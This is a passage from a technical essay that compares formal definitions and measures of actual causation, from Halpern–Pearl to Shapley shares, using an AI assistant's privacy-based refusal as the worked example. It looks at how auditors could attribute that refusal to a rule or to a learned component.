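| Productive actual causation | cause | cause | covers single variables only |

### Does a contingency that never occurred show anything?

The earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions count the rule as a cause by considering a hypothetical case in which the network would have allowed the request. A critic can object that the network did refuse it, and that it's unclear why the hypothetical case should show anything about what caused the actual refusal.

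The worry is partly justified, because suppositions of this kind can make strange things count as causes. Halpern repeats an example from Jonathan Livengood in which candidate A wins an election with 17 votes to B's 2 and C's 0. Suppose 8 of A's voters had chosen C. The count would be 9 for A, 2 for B and 8 for C, and if one of B's voters then also switched to C, A would only tie. The 2001 and 2005 definitions therefore count the votes for B as causes of A's victory. The 2015 definition avoids this result because it doesn't allow moving the 8 votes. Andreas and Günther also question the motivation for such suppositions, which they consider poor if the only reason to allow them is that they solve overdetermination.

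Halpern and Pearl defend this by saying that changing the witness removes side effects that mask the candidate's influence, and that (b) keeps the change from interfering with the process under study. Their defense works well for the parallel vote. In the actual decision, the rule's objection reached the arbiter, and a single objection is enough for the arbiter to refuse. Switching off only the rule doesn't reveal either fact, because the network's objection still leads to a refusal. Lee and Bareinboim also allow a witness to take a value it never had, but only if changing the candidate would leave the witness unchanged. L meets that restriction, because the network returns "refuse" whether or not the rule fires.

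The rival definitions also depend on cases that never arose. In the NESS test, R = 1 must be sufficient whatever values the other variables take, including L = 0, where the network has no objection. Andreas and Günther say that they solve overdetermination "without invoking any contingency". They never set L to 0, but they leave it open, so their conclusion must also hold if L is 0. Even the 2015 definition makes the refusal disappear by setting both R and L to 0, though it treats L as part of the cause, while the earlier definitions treat it as part of the witness.

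So the contingency shows that the rule's firing was sufficient for the refusal in this decision, but not that it was necessary.

There is a more serious difficulty, which affects all the definitions that make the rule a cause. Suppose the employer asks for the diagnosis and the rule fires, but the employee never gave one, so the file is empty. Let E be 1 if the file is empty and N be 1 if no diagnosis gets out:

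N = R OR E

This has the same form as V = R OR L, and both R and E are 1. Any definition that uses only the equations and the values must therefore treat the rule the same way in both cases. Yet it would be odd to say that the rule kept the diagnosis private when there was no diagnosis to disclose. Philosophers call this problem bogus prevention. In the standard example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. Halpern says most people would deny that the antidote caused the drinker's survival, but the 2001 and 2005 definitions count it as a cause. Andreas and Günther admit that their analysis has the same problem.

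Halpern's remedy is to add information about what is normal and to disregard suppositions that are less normal than what actually happened, such as someone poisoning the coffee. Andreas and Günther doubt that causation depends on what is normal. They suspect that the missing ingredient is a distinction between events and absences, and they say their later theory, in *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, can handle cases with identical structures. On either approach, V = R OR L isn't enough to establish that the rule caused the refusal. One also needs to know that there was a diagnosis to protect and that L = 1 stands for an objection the network actually returned.

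### Is "part of a cause" enough?

A company that cites the rule as its reason will prefer "cause" to "part of a cause". Andreas and Günther also prefer "cause", and they criticize the 2015 definition because under it neither soldier's shot is a cause of the prisoner's death. Halpern replies that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under the 2015 definition. If he is right, the company can still say that the rule caused the refusal, and the two sides disagree only about a technical label.

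Halpern's 2015 definition distinguishes two kinds of arbiter that the earlier versions treat alike. If the arbiter requires both objections to refuse, each objection is a but-for cause and therefore a full cause under every version. If it needs only one, each objection is part of a cause under the 2015 definition but still a full cause under the earlier versions. This difference matters to anyone deciding whether to delete the rule, because deleting it would turn the refusal into a disclosure under the first arbiter and change nothing under the second.

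But the label "part of a cause" can wrongly suggest that the rule explains the refusal incompletely. Halpern and Pearl observe in *Causes and Explanations* that if either of two matches could burn down the forest, citing one of them is a reasonable explanation of the fire. If the fire needed both, citing just one leaves open what else happened. Similarly, the rule explains the assistant's refusal well under the arbiter that makes it only part of a cause, and incompletely under the arbiter that makes it a full cause.

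*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) raises a further problem. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and he dies. If Julie could have given nothing, changing her dose alone would have saved him, so under the 2015 definition Jane is not part of a cause. But if Julie's only alternative was half a dose, saving Bob would have required changing both doses, and Jane becomes part of a cause. Jane's status under the NESS test changes in the same way. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why it should depend on what Julie could have done instead, and proposes that "cause" should mean anything that contributed to the outcome, which makes Jane a cause in both versions.

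The refusal avoids this problem as long as the network could have returned no objection. The network's objection and the rule's are then equally strong, and neither can make the other redundant, as Julie's full dose makes Jane's. Even so, "part of a cause" is too weak a description for someone citing the rule as the reason, because it also applies to the antidote in the unpoisoned coffee and to one of three withdrawn objections in the vote of seven checks. The company can make the stronger and more useful claim that the rule's firing was sufficient for the refusal. To be accurate, it should add that the network's judgment was sufficient too.

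### How an added variable changes the verdict

The 2015 verdict also depends on how much detail the model includes. Halpern shows this with the forest fire, and the same steps work for the assistant. Add three variables that record how the refusal came about:

A = R AND NOT L (the rule alone objected)

B = L AND NOT R (the network alone objected)

C = R AND L (both objected)

V = A OR B OR C

The assistant refuses in the same cases as before, but we can now hold B at its actual value of 0 while setting R to 0. A and C then also become 0, so the assistant no longer refuses, and R = 1 is a full cause under the 2015 definition. L = 1 is also a full cause, by the same reasoning. Halpern considers this a strength of the definition, because including these variables suggests that the modeler cares how the outcome came about, and without the rule it would have come about differently.

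A smaller addition, keeping only B so that V = R OR B, favors the rule. Holding B at 0 and setting R to 0 removes the refusal, so R = 1 is a cause. Setting L to 0 changes nothing while R is 1, so L = 1 is no longer even part of a cause. Halpern accepts this result as well, because the question in such a model is whether the rule was responsible. A company that wanted credit for its principle could therefore get it by adding one variable to the causal model, without changing the assistant's code.

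In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl say that one could distinguish Suzy from Billy by giving the bottle a separate value for "shattered as a result of Suzy's rock", but that this "borders on cheating" because it almost writes the answer into the model. Adding B to a model of a parallel vote raises the same concern. The arbiter takes R and L directly and never checks whether the network objected alone, so B doesn't describe any step in the decision. If the arbiter computed and used B, the variable would belong in the model, but the system would then give the rule priority and would no longer be a simple parallel vote.

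### What an auditor can write

Suppose an auditor uses the 2015 definition and concludes that neither the rule nor the network was a cause alone. In the report, "neither alone caused the refusal" would be a poor way to put this. Most readers would take it to mean that the assistant needed both objections, when in fact either was enough. The auditor could write instead:

> The health-information rule fired, and the learned component separately returned "refuse". Either is enough for the arbiter to refuse, so only removing both would have changed this verdict.

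This entry is compatible with every definition in the table, so the auditor doesn't have to choose among them. The auditor does need records of R and L for this request, the arbiter's code or a test of it, and reason to believe that the network didn't use the rule's output. If the log contains only R, the auditor can report that the rule fired and was enough for the refusal, but not whether there was a second sufficient ground.

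The auditor can't conclude from this finding that the rule was irrelevant, or that "the assistant would have disclosed the diagnosis without the rule", which is false for this request. To claim that the rule was responsible and the network was not, the auditor would need evidence of a difference between them, and there is none in a parallel vote. The finding also doesn't justify dividing the credit equally, because none of these definitions measures how much each part contributed.

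"The assistant refused because the rule fired" is harder to judge. It's acceptable if "because" means that the rule's firing was a sufficient ground that reached the arbiter, but false if readers will take it to mean that the assistant would otherwise have answered. Halpern and Pearl describe a similar ambiguity in statements that contrast what happened with an alternative. On one reading, "the rule's firing rather than its silence caused the refusal" means both that the firing was a cause and that silence would have prevented the refusal. Here, silence would not have prevented it. An employee who reads the shorter sentence may well assume that it would have, and conclude that the rule alone protected the diagnosis.

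## Preemption: when one part decides and the other is a backup

A parallel vote treats the rule and the learned judgment alike, so no definition could favor one over the other. But in the guard, the filter and the fixed-priority arbiter, one part's output becomes the verdict and the other's goes unused. This looks like preemption, but whether the definitions agree depends on the design and on how much of it the causal model includes.

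### The guard

To trace what the guard does, let P be 1 if the learned component proposes a refusal:

P = L

G = R AND NOT P

V = P OR G

When R and L are both 1, P is 1, G is 0 and V is 1, so the employer receives the learned component's proposal.

The but-for test finds no cause here. If L is 0, so is P, and the guard steps in and refuses. If R is 0, the proposal goes through as before. But Halpern's 2015 definition lets one hold other variables at their actual values while changing the candidate. With G held at 0, setting L to 0 makes P 0 and V = 0 OR 0 = 0, so the learned judgment is a cause. The rule doesn't pass this test, because V stays at 1 as long as P is 1. The rule was part of a cause in the parallel vote, but it isn't here, because the learned judgment passes alone and any larger set that includes it contains more than is needed.

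These are the equations for Suzy and Billy with different letters. L corresponds to Suzy's throw, P to her rock hitting the bottle, R to Billy's throw and G to his rock hitting it. The guard, like Billy's rock, would have produced the same result a moment later.

### Dependence and production

Ned Hall would say that the learned judgment produced the refusal, although the refusal did not depend on it. In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Hall argues that "cause" covers both production and dependence. Production is transitive, runs through an unbroken sequence of intermediate steps, and is intrinsic, meaning that the process itself and the laws of nature are enough to determine its causal structure. Dependence need not have any of these properties.

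Intrinsicness, the idea that the causal structure of a process depends only on the process itself, gives a good argument that the judgment causes the refusal even when the assistant has a guard. Without the guard, the request leads to a judgment, the judgment to a proposal and the proposal to a refusal, and nobody would doubt that the judgment caused the refusal. Installing a guard adds a check that the proposal passes, but otherwise leaves those steps unchanged. So if intrinsicness is true, the judgment still caused the refusal.

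Hall also holds that omissions, or failures of something to happen, can be causes and effects in the sense of dependence but not in the sense of production. This matters for the employee, who cares less about the refusal message than about the diagnosis staying private. The learned judgment produced the message, which is an event. But the diagnosis staying private is an omission, so on Hall's view it can only have depended on something, and it depended on neither the rule alone nor the learned judgment alone.

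### The filter

Under a filter, the learned component never judges disclosure. L describes only what it would have concluded, so the model needs another variable for what it did. Let J be 1 if the learned component weighs disclosure and rejects it:

J = L AND NOT R

V = R OR J

When R and L are both 1, J is 0 and V is 1. If we hold J at 0 and set R to 0, V becomes 0. Under the 2015 definition, the rule is therefore a cause of the refusal, and the learned judgment is neither a cause nor part of one. These are the guard's equations with R and L exchanged.

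The reversal seems right, but it relies on holding J at 0 while changing R, and in the real system J would not stay at 0. Without the rule, disclosure would again be among the options, and the learned component would reject it. Holding a variable fixed in this way also counts things as causes that most people would not call causes.

### The switch problem

Suppose the engineers add a router that sends each request to only one part. Let S be 1 if the request goes to the rule layer and 0 if it goes to the learned component:

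V = (S AND R) OR (NOT S AND L)

If R and L are both 1, the assistant refuses whichever route the request takes. The routing looks like a switch, a variable that affects how an outcome comes about but not whether it does. The usual example in philosophy is a railway switch that sends a train down one of two tracks to the same station.

Lee and Bareinboim give the example of a lamp with two circuits. A switch powers one circuit or the other, and the lamp lights if either has power. The 2015 definition counts the switch as a cause of the light, because if one holds the unused circuit off and flips the switch, the lamp goes dark. The same reasoning made the learned judgment a cause in the guard. A 2018 definition by Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens doesn't count the switch as a cause, because it requires that a cause's alternative value not lead to the same outcome. But it also excludes Suzy's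 throw, because if she doesn't throw, Billy's rock breaks the bottle.

Their own definition, productive actual causation, is meant to accept Suzy's throw and reject the switch. It has three conditions:

- Dependence: some alternative value of the candidate, together with changes to witness variables, makes the outcome disappear. A variable can be a witness only if changing the candidate would leave it alone, and every change must be needed.
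- Production: a path leads from the candidate to the outcome, and every variable along it changes and is itself a cause of the outcome.
- Asymmetry: if the candidate had taken its alternative value, that value would not have met the first two conditions for the same outcome.

The guard's learned judgment meets all three conditions. Changing L does not change R, so R can be the witness, and setting both to 0 removes the refusal. The path runs through P, which changes and is itself a cause. If L had been 0, the guard would still have refused, but changing L back to 1 could never remove that refusal, so L = 0 fails the dependence condition. The rule fails the production condition because its only path to the verdict runs through G, which is 0 both in fact and after the changes needed to remove the refusal.

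The router fails the asymmetry condition. S = 1 meets the first two conditions because setting S and L to 0 removes the refusal. But if S had been 0, setting S to 1 and R to 0 would have removed it in the same way, so neither choice of route is a cause of the refusal.

### When the model leaves out the steps

Lee and Bareinboim also show that preemption can look exactly like a switch. Write the guard as a single equation, V = L OR (R AND NOT L), and treat the rule's firing as a fixed background fact. With R at 1, this becomes

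V = L OR NOT L

which is always 1. A switch with its circuits left out has the same equation. Any definition that rejects switches must therefore reject the learned judgment in this model too. They conclude that the difference between preemption and switching has to come from the model, since no definition can find it in equations that don't contain it.

Adding steps doesn't always help. In early preemption, the backup never starts, as when Billy sees Suzy throw and so doesn't throw his own rock. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, this counts as a switch, because Suzy's throw determines what Billy does, so no variable can serve as a witness.

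The filter has this structure. If the learned component's disposition to refuse is a background fact, J is NOT R. Changing R then changes J, so J can't be a witness, and the refusal remains, so the rule is not a cause. But if the disposition is a variable in the model, L, changing R doesn't affect L, and setting both R and L to 0 removes the refusal. The other two conditions also hold, so the rule is a cause.

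| Definition | Guard: learned judgment | Filter with L as a variable: rule | Filter with L in the background: rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 | cause | cause | cause |
| Counterfactual NESS | cause | cause | cause |
| Beckers–Vennekens, 2018 | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Productive actual causation | cause | cause | not a cause |

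The same can be done with the guard, since a model that treats R as background turns the learned judgment into a switch, but there is usually less reason to build that model. A guard generally has to check the rule before it can approve a proposal, so R describes a check that took place, whereas in a filter L describes a judgment that the learned component never made.

### Does the filter's rule cause the refusal?

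Intrinsicness supports counting the rule as a cause. Of the 1,000 requests for health information in the earlier example, the learned component alone would have let 30 through. A filter handles all 1,000 the same way. The rule fires and removes disclosure from the options, and the assistant refuses. The rule is a but-for cause of refusal in those 30. Since the process is the same in the other 970, it's hard to see how a judgment the system never used could stop the rule from being a cause there too.

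Dyrkolbotn offers another reason to count even the railway switch as a cause. A tree might have been lying across the other track, and then the switch would clearly have contributed to the train's arrival. Similarly, the network might have been down when the employer's request came in. But this defense depends on a possibility that the model leaves out, and Dyrkolbotn accepts that the real issue is whether one may question the model in this way.

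One can argue against crediting the rule because the network was disposed to refuse anyway. The rule settled only whether disclosure was missing as an option or was considered and rejected. Northcott (2021), in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, argues that a simple counterfactual theory is defensible in some preemption cases despite contrary intuitions, at least if we read causal claims as contrasts. On that reading, the claim is that the rule's firing rather than not firing caused a refusal rather than a disclosure. That claim is false, because the network would also have refused if the rule had not fired.

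Whether the rule causes the refusal also depends on how the engineers wrote the filter. If the code sends a refusal as soon as the rule fires, a direct causal chain runs from the rule to the message. If the code deletes disclosure from a list of options and runs the network on what is left, the network outputs the refusal, and the rule only removes something that might have prevented it. Hall calls this double prevention and uses it to show that dependence can occur without production. In this kind of filter, the refusal doesn't depend on the rule either, so the rule arguably doesn't cause the refusal in either of Hall's senses. Productive actual causation is more lenient about such chains and counts a fighter pilot who shoots down an interceptor as a cause of the bombing that the interceptor would have stopped.

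Lee and Bareinboim think Suzy is still a cause when Billy withdraws early, and they suggest two ways to repair the model that implies otherwise. One borrows the legal doctrine that a voluntary act by another person breaks a causal chain. The modeler treats Billy's decision as his own, cuts its link to Suzy's throw and holds it at "doesn't throw". Suzy's throw then makes the difference. This repair fits a filter poorly, because the network did not choose to stay out of the decision; the code never gave it disclosure to consider.

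The other repair is to record in the outcome how it came about, which they illustrate with a file server. Alice and Bob each send a file, and the server's policy decides what it keeps:

| Policy | What the server keeps | Causes of that result |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | the first file, Alice's | Alice's request |
| Overwrite | the last file, Bob's | Bob's request |
| Merge | both files | both requests |

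If the outcome is only that some file appeared, all three policies reduce to an OR and both requests are causes. The four definitions that Lee and Bareinboim compare agree in all these cases, so the definitions no longer conflict once the outcome is specific enough.

For the assistant, this means asking what caused a more specific refusal, such as a message to the employer that reads "refused under the health-information rule". Without the rule, the message would have given another reason or none, so the rule is a but-for cause of it. If the assistant lists every reason it has, as under the merge policy, the message depends on both parts. But the employee's privacy depends on whether the diagnosis got out, not on how the message was worded. A company can therefore show that its rule caused the message without showing that the rule made any difference to the employee.

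A better definition may not end this disagreement. In the survey *Metaphysics of Causation*, Kistler (2025) finds that none of the main accounts gives a complete reductive analysis of causation, although some distinguish useful concepts of it. When a filter sends the refusal itself, there is a good case for calling the rule the cause if we are asking how the refusal came about, but a poor one if we are asking what kept the diagnosis private. The case for the rule is weaker when the filter only edits the list of options.

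### Fixed priority and trumping

When a fixed-priority arbiter runs both parts and then discards the learned judgment, the rule trumps it. *Trumping Preemption* (Schaffer 2000) introduced trumping as a new kind of preemption. In Schaffer's example, a law of magic says that the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, Morgana casts the same spell at six, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Schaffer holds that only Merlin's spell is a cause. In a more familiar version, a major and a sergeant both order soldiers to advance, and the soldiers obey the major, who has the higher rank.

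To see what priority does, let the rule layer return "refuse", "permit" or nothing:

| Change | Rule's answer | Learned judgment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Delete the rule | nothing | refuse | refuse |
| Reverse the rule | permit | refuse | permit |
| Reverse the learned judgment | refuse | permit | refuse |

Deleting the rule leaves the verdict unchanged, but reversing the rule from "refuse" to "permit" changes it. Reversing the learned judgment has no effect. Whether the rule's refusal passes the but-for test therefore depends on whether we compare it with a "permit" from the rule or with no answer from the rule at all.

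Each contrast suits a different question. A company deciding whether it still needs the rule should compare having the rule with having no rule, since nobody is proposing a rule that requires disclosure. Someone asking whether the assistant follows its written rules should compare the rule with its opposite. Halpern's 2015 definition allows any alternative value that would change the outcome, so the rule counts as a full cause. The learned judgment is not part of a cause, because changing the rule's answer is enough to change the outcome.

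This result depends on the rule layer being able to permit requests as well as prohibit them. If it could only prohibit, the rule layer and the learned judgment would have the same causal status, as in the parallel vote. So adding a permitting rule would mean that the learned judgment no longer counts as a cause, even though the new rule never fires on this request. Dyrkolbotn's objection about the poisoners, that Jane's status should not depend on what Julie could have done instead, also applies here.

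Nor do the reversals show how the arbiter reached the verdict. Compare two arbiters:

- Arbiter A returns the rule's answer if there is one, and otherwise the learned judgment.
- Arbiter B permits if the rule permits, and otherwise refuses if either part objects.

A and B give the same verdict for all six combinations of answers, so you can't tell them apart by changing only the two answers and observing only the verdict. But when both parts object, A drops the learned judgment, while B counts both objections, as a parallel vote does.

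Bernstein, in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, doubts that trumping is a separate category. Her example is a safe that, at midnight, obeys the first lock command it received that day. Remote control A sends a command at 6 a.m. and remote control B sends one at noon. If the safe selects A's command at 6 a.m., B's command is inactive from the start, which is early preemption. If the safe compares the times only at midnight, both commands have arrived and either would have been enough to lock it, which she considers overdetermination. She calls it asymmetric because the losing command is a "funny sort of cause" whose contribution the safe blocks only at the end.

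She objects to the late reading partly because no law of nature lets two processes finish and only then determines which one takes effect. This objection applies to magic spells but not to an arbiter, where a line of code does the check. Her other argument, that nothing distinguishes the losing process from the winning one before the check, applies better to arbiters. But in arbiter A, the check is itself a step toward the verdict, and the learned judgment gets no further. If the outcome is the verdict and not the arrival of the two answers, it seems reasonable to say that the rule preempted the learned judgment at the last step.

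### Which steps a log needs

Dyrkolbotn argues that "preemption requires proof", meaning that something that looks like a cause should count as one unless a variable that is not itself a cause shows that something blocked it. He thinks the Halpern–Pearl definitions give the right answer about Billy for a poor reason. They exclude his throw because Suzy's is enough by itself, but to show that hers is enough, they suppose that she doesn't throw and that Billy's rock still misses, which is impossible in the model. The derivation for the guard is odd in the same way, since it supposes that the learned component proposes disclosure, the rule forbids it and the guard does nothing. Dyrkolbotn's simpler reason for excluding the throw is that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle.

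The guard and the filter can supply that kind of proof, because G = 0 shows that the guard never acted and J = 0 shows that the learned component never rejected disclosure. The table for fixed priority can't, because it contains only the two answers and the verdict, with no record that the arbiter set the learned judgment aside. By Dyrkolbotn's standard, the learned judgment should still count as a cause until somebody produces that record, and arbiter B shows why requiring one is reasonable.

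| Design | Steps to log | Evidence that the backup did not operate |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | the proposal before the check, and whether the guard changed it | the guard left the proposal alone |
| Filter | the options removed, and the options the learned component received | disclosure was not among the options it received |
| Fixed priority | both answers, and which of them the arbiter used | the arbiter dropped the learned judgment |

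The code that carries out each step should write the entries. A field that a reporting tool fills in afterwards, such as "decided by: rule", adds a variable to the model but no evidence about the system.

Adding variables to a model doesn't always settle the verdict, either. Lee and Bareinboim cite Halpern's result that the Halpern–Pearl verdict can alternate forever between "cause" and "not a cause" as variables are added, even if none of the model's existing counterfactuals change. They prove that their own definition settles on "not a cause" in that construction, but it is an open question whether its verdicts always stay the same when variables are added this way.

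A filter's log also can't contain L, because the learned component never received the option to disclose. To find out whether the rule had a backup, an engineer has to rerun the learned component on the same request with that option restored. If the component refuses, it was a backup. If it discloses, the rule was a but-for cause of the original refusal, and the definitions give the same answer.

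## Measuring how much each part contributed

The definitions of cause only classify a rule as a cause or not, so a rule with one backup can be classified the same way as a rule with ten. Several measures instead assign a number to how much the rule contributed. For the refusal to disclose the diagnosis, the rule's score ranges from 0 to 1 across these measures because they measure different things.

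### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, build on the 2001 Halpern–Pearl definition, which allows changes to the witness before one tests the candidate. They count those changes. If k is the smallest number of changes that makes the outcome depend on the candidate, the candidate's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. After an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

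In the parallel vote, the refusal would depend on the rule only if the network's objection were removed. That is one change, so the rule's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and so is the learned judgment's. These add up to 1, but degrees of responsibility don't have to. In the 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. If a part has a degree of 1, its failure alone would change the outcome. If every part has a degree of 1/3, the outcome would stay the same after any two failures. On this reading, a low degree counts in the employee's favor, and a high degree for the company's rule would be a weakness, because it would mean the rule had no backup.

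The numbers are different in the guard case. With the idle guard held fixed, as before, the refusal depends on the learned judgment without any further change, so the learned judgment's degree is 1. The rule's is 0 because it isn't a cause. But this assumes, oddly, that the guard would ignore a forbidden proposal. Chockler and Halpern consider excluding such settings. If they are excluded, Suzy's degree when her rock hits first falls to 1/2, and so does the learned judgment's. The degree of 1 describes how the decision was reached, but 1/2 is the better guide to the employee's safety because the guard would have caught a mistake.

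Their degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility, given what somebody knew beforehand. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if nobody knows who has the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. For the assistant, suppose that the learned component's output varies between runs and that it refuses the employer's request in 93 percent of them. An engineer who knows that the rule will fire, but not what the network will return, can calculate for the rule:

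0.93 × 1/2 + 0.07 × 1 = 0.535

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But it doesn't measure moral responsibility, and Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken.

### Necessity and sufficiency

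Judea Pearl's measures treat the but-for test as a matter of probability. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) gives three:

- The probability of necessity is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the candidate, given that both did occur.
- The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the candidate would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.
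- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the probability that the outcome would occur with the candidate and not without it.

The rule fired and the assistant refused. Without the rule, the assistant would have disclosed the diagnosis only if the network had let the request through. The chance of that was 0.07, so this is the rule's probability of necessity. Once we know from the log that the network refused on this run, the probability drops to 0, which matches the result of the but-for test. Across the 1,000 requests in the earlier example, the probability is 0.03, because the network would have let 30 of them through. All three figures are correct, but the first applies to this request, the second to this run, and the third to the rule's record.

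A filter's log can't reduce the figure to 0, and rerunning the learned component may not help. If the component's output varies, another refusal doesn't establish what it would have done the first time, so 0.07 may be the best figure available.

The probability of sufficiency is calculated from the test runs in which the engineer switched the rule off and the diagnosis was disclosed. The rule's is 1, because it would have prevented every one of those disclosures. The learned judgment's is also 1, because a rejection by the network would have prevented them too. The rule's probability of necessity and sufficiency is 0.07, because the rule changes the outcome only when the network would have allowed the request.

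Engineers can run such tests. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) covers the harder case where researchers have only experimental and observational data and partial knowledge of the causal structure, so they can only calculate upper and lower bounds on the probabilities of causation.

A company considering deleting the rule needs to know its probability of necessity, while a company considering adding it needs to know its probability of sufficiency. So the same rule can be well worth adding to an assistant that leaks diagnoses and make almost no difference in one that already refuses to disclose them.

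### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total among the members of a team. Each member's share is the amount the total rises when that member is added, averaged over every order in which the members could be added one at a time. Here the total is the probability of refusal, which is 0 with neither part, 0.93 with the learned component alone, and 1 with the rule alone or with both.

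If the rule comes first, it adds 1 and the learned component adds nothing. If the learned component comes first, it adds 0.93 and the rule adds the remaining 0.07. The averages are:

Rule: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.07 = 0.535

Learned component: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.93 = 0.465

If the log shows that the network refused on this run, 1 replaces 0.93 and each part gets 0.5.

Shapley shares can reflect differences that the degree of responsibility misses. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) has an example with three players in which either the first and third or the second and third could have changed the outcome together. All three have a degree of 1/2, although the third player belongs to both pairs. An assistant would have this structure if it refused whenever the rule fired or two networks both objected:

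V = R OR (L₁ AND L₂)

When all three object, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though the rule is enough on its own and neither network is. The Shapley value gives the rule 2/3 and each network 1/6, because the rule makes the difference in every order except those where both networks come before it. *A Game-Theoretic Account* points out that such a share compares the parts within one model, whereas Chockler and Halpern designed their degree for comparisons between models.

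### Why a half share is not half a reason

The table gives the rule's figures under three arbiters and shows why a share of 0.5 does not mean that the rule supplied half of what the refusal needed. The degree of responsibility uses the logged values, R = L = 1, while the other rows treat the learned judgment as unknown.

| Measure for the rule | Parallel vote | Guard | Arbiter that needs both objections |
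|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Shapley share | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.465 |

When the arbiter needs both objections to refuse, no refusal can happen without the rule. Yet the rule's Shapley share is lower there than in the parallel vote, where deleting the rule would change only 7 percent of runs. If the network is certain to object, the share is 0.5 under both arbiters. You therefore can't tell from a share of 0.5 whether the rule is only necessary for a refusal or only sufficient for one.

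The share also depends on how many other parts there are. Suppose the company adds a second network to the parallel vote, and all three parts are certain to object. The rule's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although its text, its code and its effect on the arbiter haven't changed. The rule is still a complete ground for refusing, and its share shrinks only because the shares have to add up to a fixed total.

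It would be fair to call each part "half a reason" when the weighted sum has the higher threshold, because neither part is enough alone, but not when it has the lower threshold, because either part is enough. Shapley shares suit a company dividing a fixed sum, such as a maintenance budget, but a company explaining a refusal to an employee shouldn't say that the rule was half the reason.

### The applicant whose credit nobody checked

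The parallel vote and the guard have identical figures in the last three rows of the table. These measures depend only on how the verdict responds to changes in R and L, which is the same in both designs. The rule therefore gets a sufficiency of 1 and a share of 0.535 even when it serves as a guard that never acted.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrate this problem with an imaginary bank. The Old Boys' Club Bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everybody else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her without looking at it:

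failed check = bad credit AND NOT female

rejected = female OR failed check

These equations are the same as the filter's, with Alice's gender in place of the rule and her bad credit in place of the network's disposition to refuse. Neither her gender nor her bad credit passes the but-for test, but Halpern's 2015 definition identifies gender as the cause when we hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a check.

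To compare numerical measures, Urbaniak and colleagues add some chance. The bank now checks 20 percent of women and 90 percent of men, and still rejects anyone it doesn't check. It approves 5 percent of the men who fail and turns down 10 percent of the women who pass. An applicant's chance of a loan is then:

| | Bad credit | Good credit |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 0.18 |
| Man | 0.045 | 0.9 |

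Good credit would raise Alice's chance to 0.18, whereas being a man would raise it only to 0.045, since a man with her credit would almost always fail the check. These are the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency for Alice, so credit gets four times the score of gender. SHAP, a popular tool that applies Shapley values to a model's inputs, also ranks credit first, with 0.174 to gender's 0.107. A score above 0 for credit is reasonable if nobody knows whether Alice was one of the few women the bank checked. But ranking credit first would lead an auditor to examine the bank's credit standards, when the policy on women kept her out.

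### Averaging over witnesses

Urbaniak and colleagues propose a measure called probabilistic causal impact. Halpern's definition requires only one witness that reveals a dependence. Their measure averages over many possible witnesses. To score one candidate, a program repeats these steps:

1. Draw values for whatever the model leaves to chance.
2. Draw a set of suspects that includes the candidate, and a set of witnesses to hold at their actual values.
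3. Run the model twice with the same draws, once with the suspects at their actual values and once with them changed.
4. Count a success if the outcome occurs in the first run and not in the second.

The score is the success rate, scaled by how often the candidate is among the suspects. For Alice, the suspects are gender and credit, and the only possible witness is whether she failed a check. Most of gender's score comes from the 70 percent of cases where the bank would check a man but not a woman. In those cases, if Alice is changed to a man and the model runs freely, she fails the check and has a 5 percent chance of getting the loan. If the fact that she failed no check is also held fixed, she is certain to get it. Gender scores 0.263 and credit 0.199. Without the witness, credit would wrongly rank first, by 0.240 to 0.210.

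Credit's score is still high for something the bank usually ignored. About 0.156 of it comes from cases in which the bank didn't check Alice, and in all of those the program changed her gender along with her credit. The effect is clearer with the assistant's guard. With R and L as suspects, the guard's action as the only possible witness, and the same even weights, the learned judgment scores 1/2 and the idle rule 1/3. In the parallel vote, which has no intermediate step to hold fixed, the rule and the learned judgment each score 1/3. The rule therefore gets the same score whether it helped produce the refusal or never acted.

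Changing only one suspect at a time would give the idle rule a score of 0, but it would also give 0 to both parts of the parallel vote, as in the but-for test. A better remedy is a filter that Urbaniak and colleagues also describe, which keeps only the sets of suspects that have a positive score and contain no smaller set that does. This leaves only the learned judgment in the guard case and both parts together in the parallel vote. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the model and the weights, the filter recovers exactly the causes in Halpern's definition.

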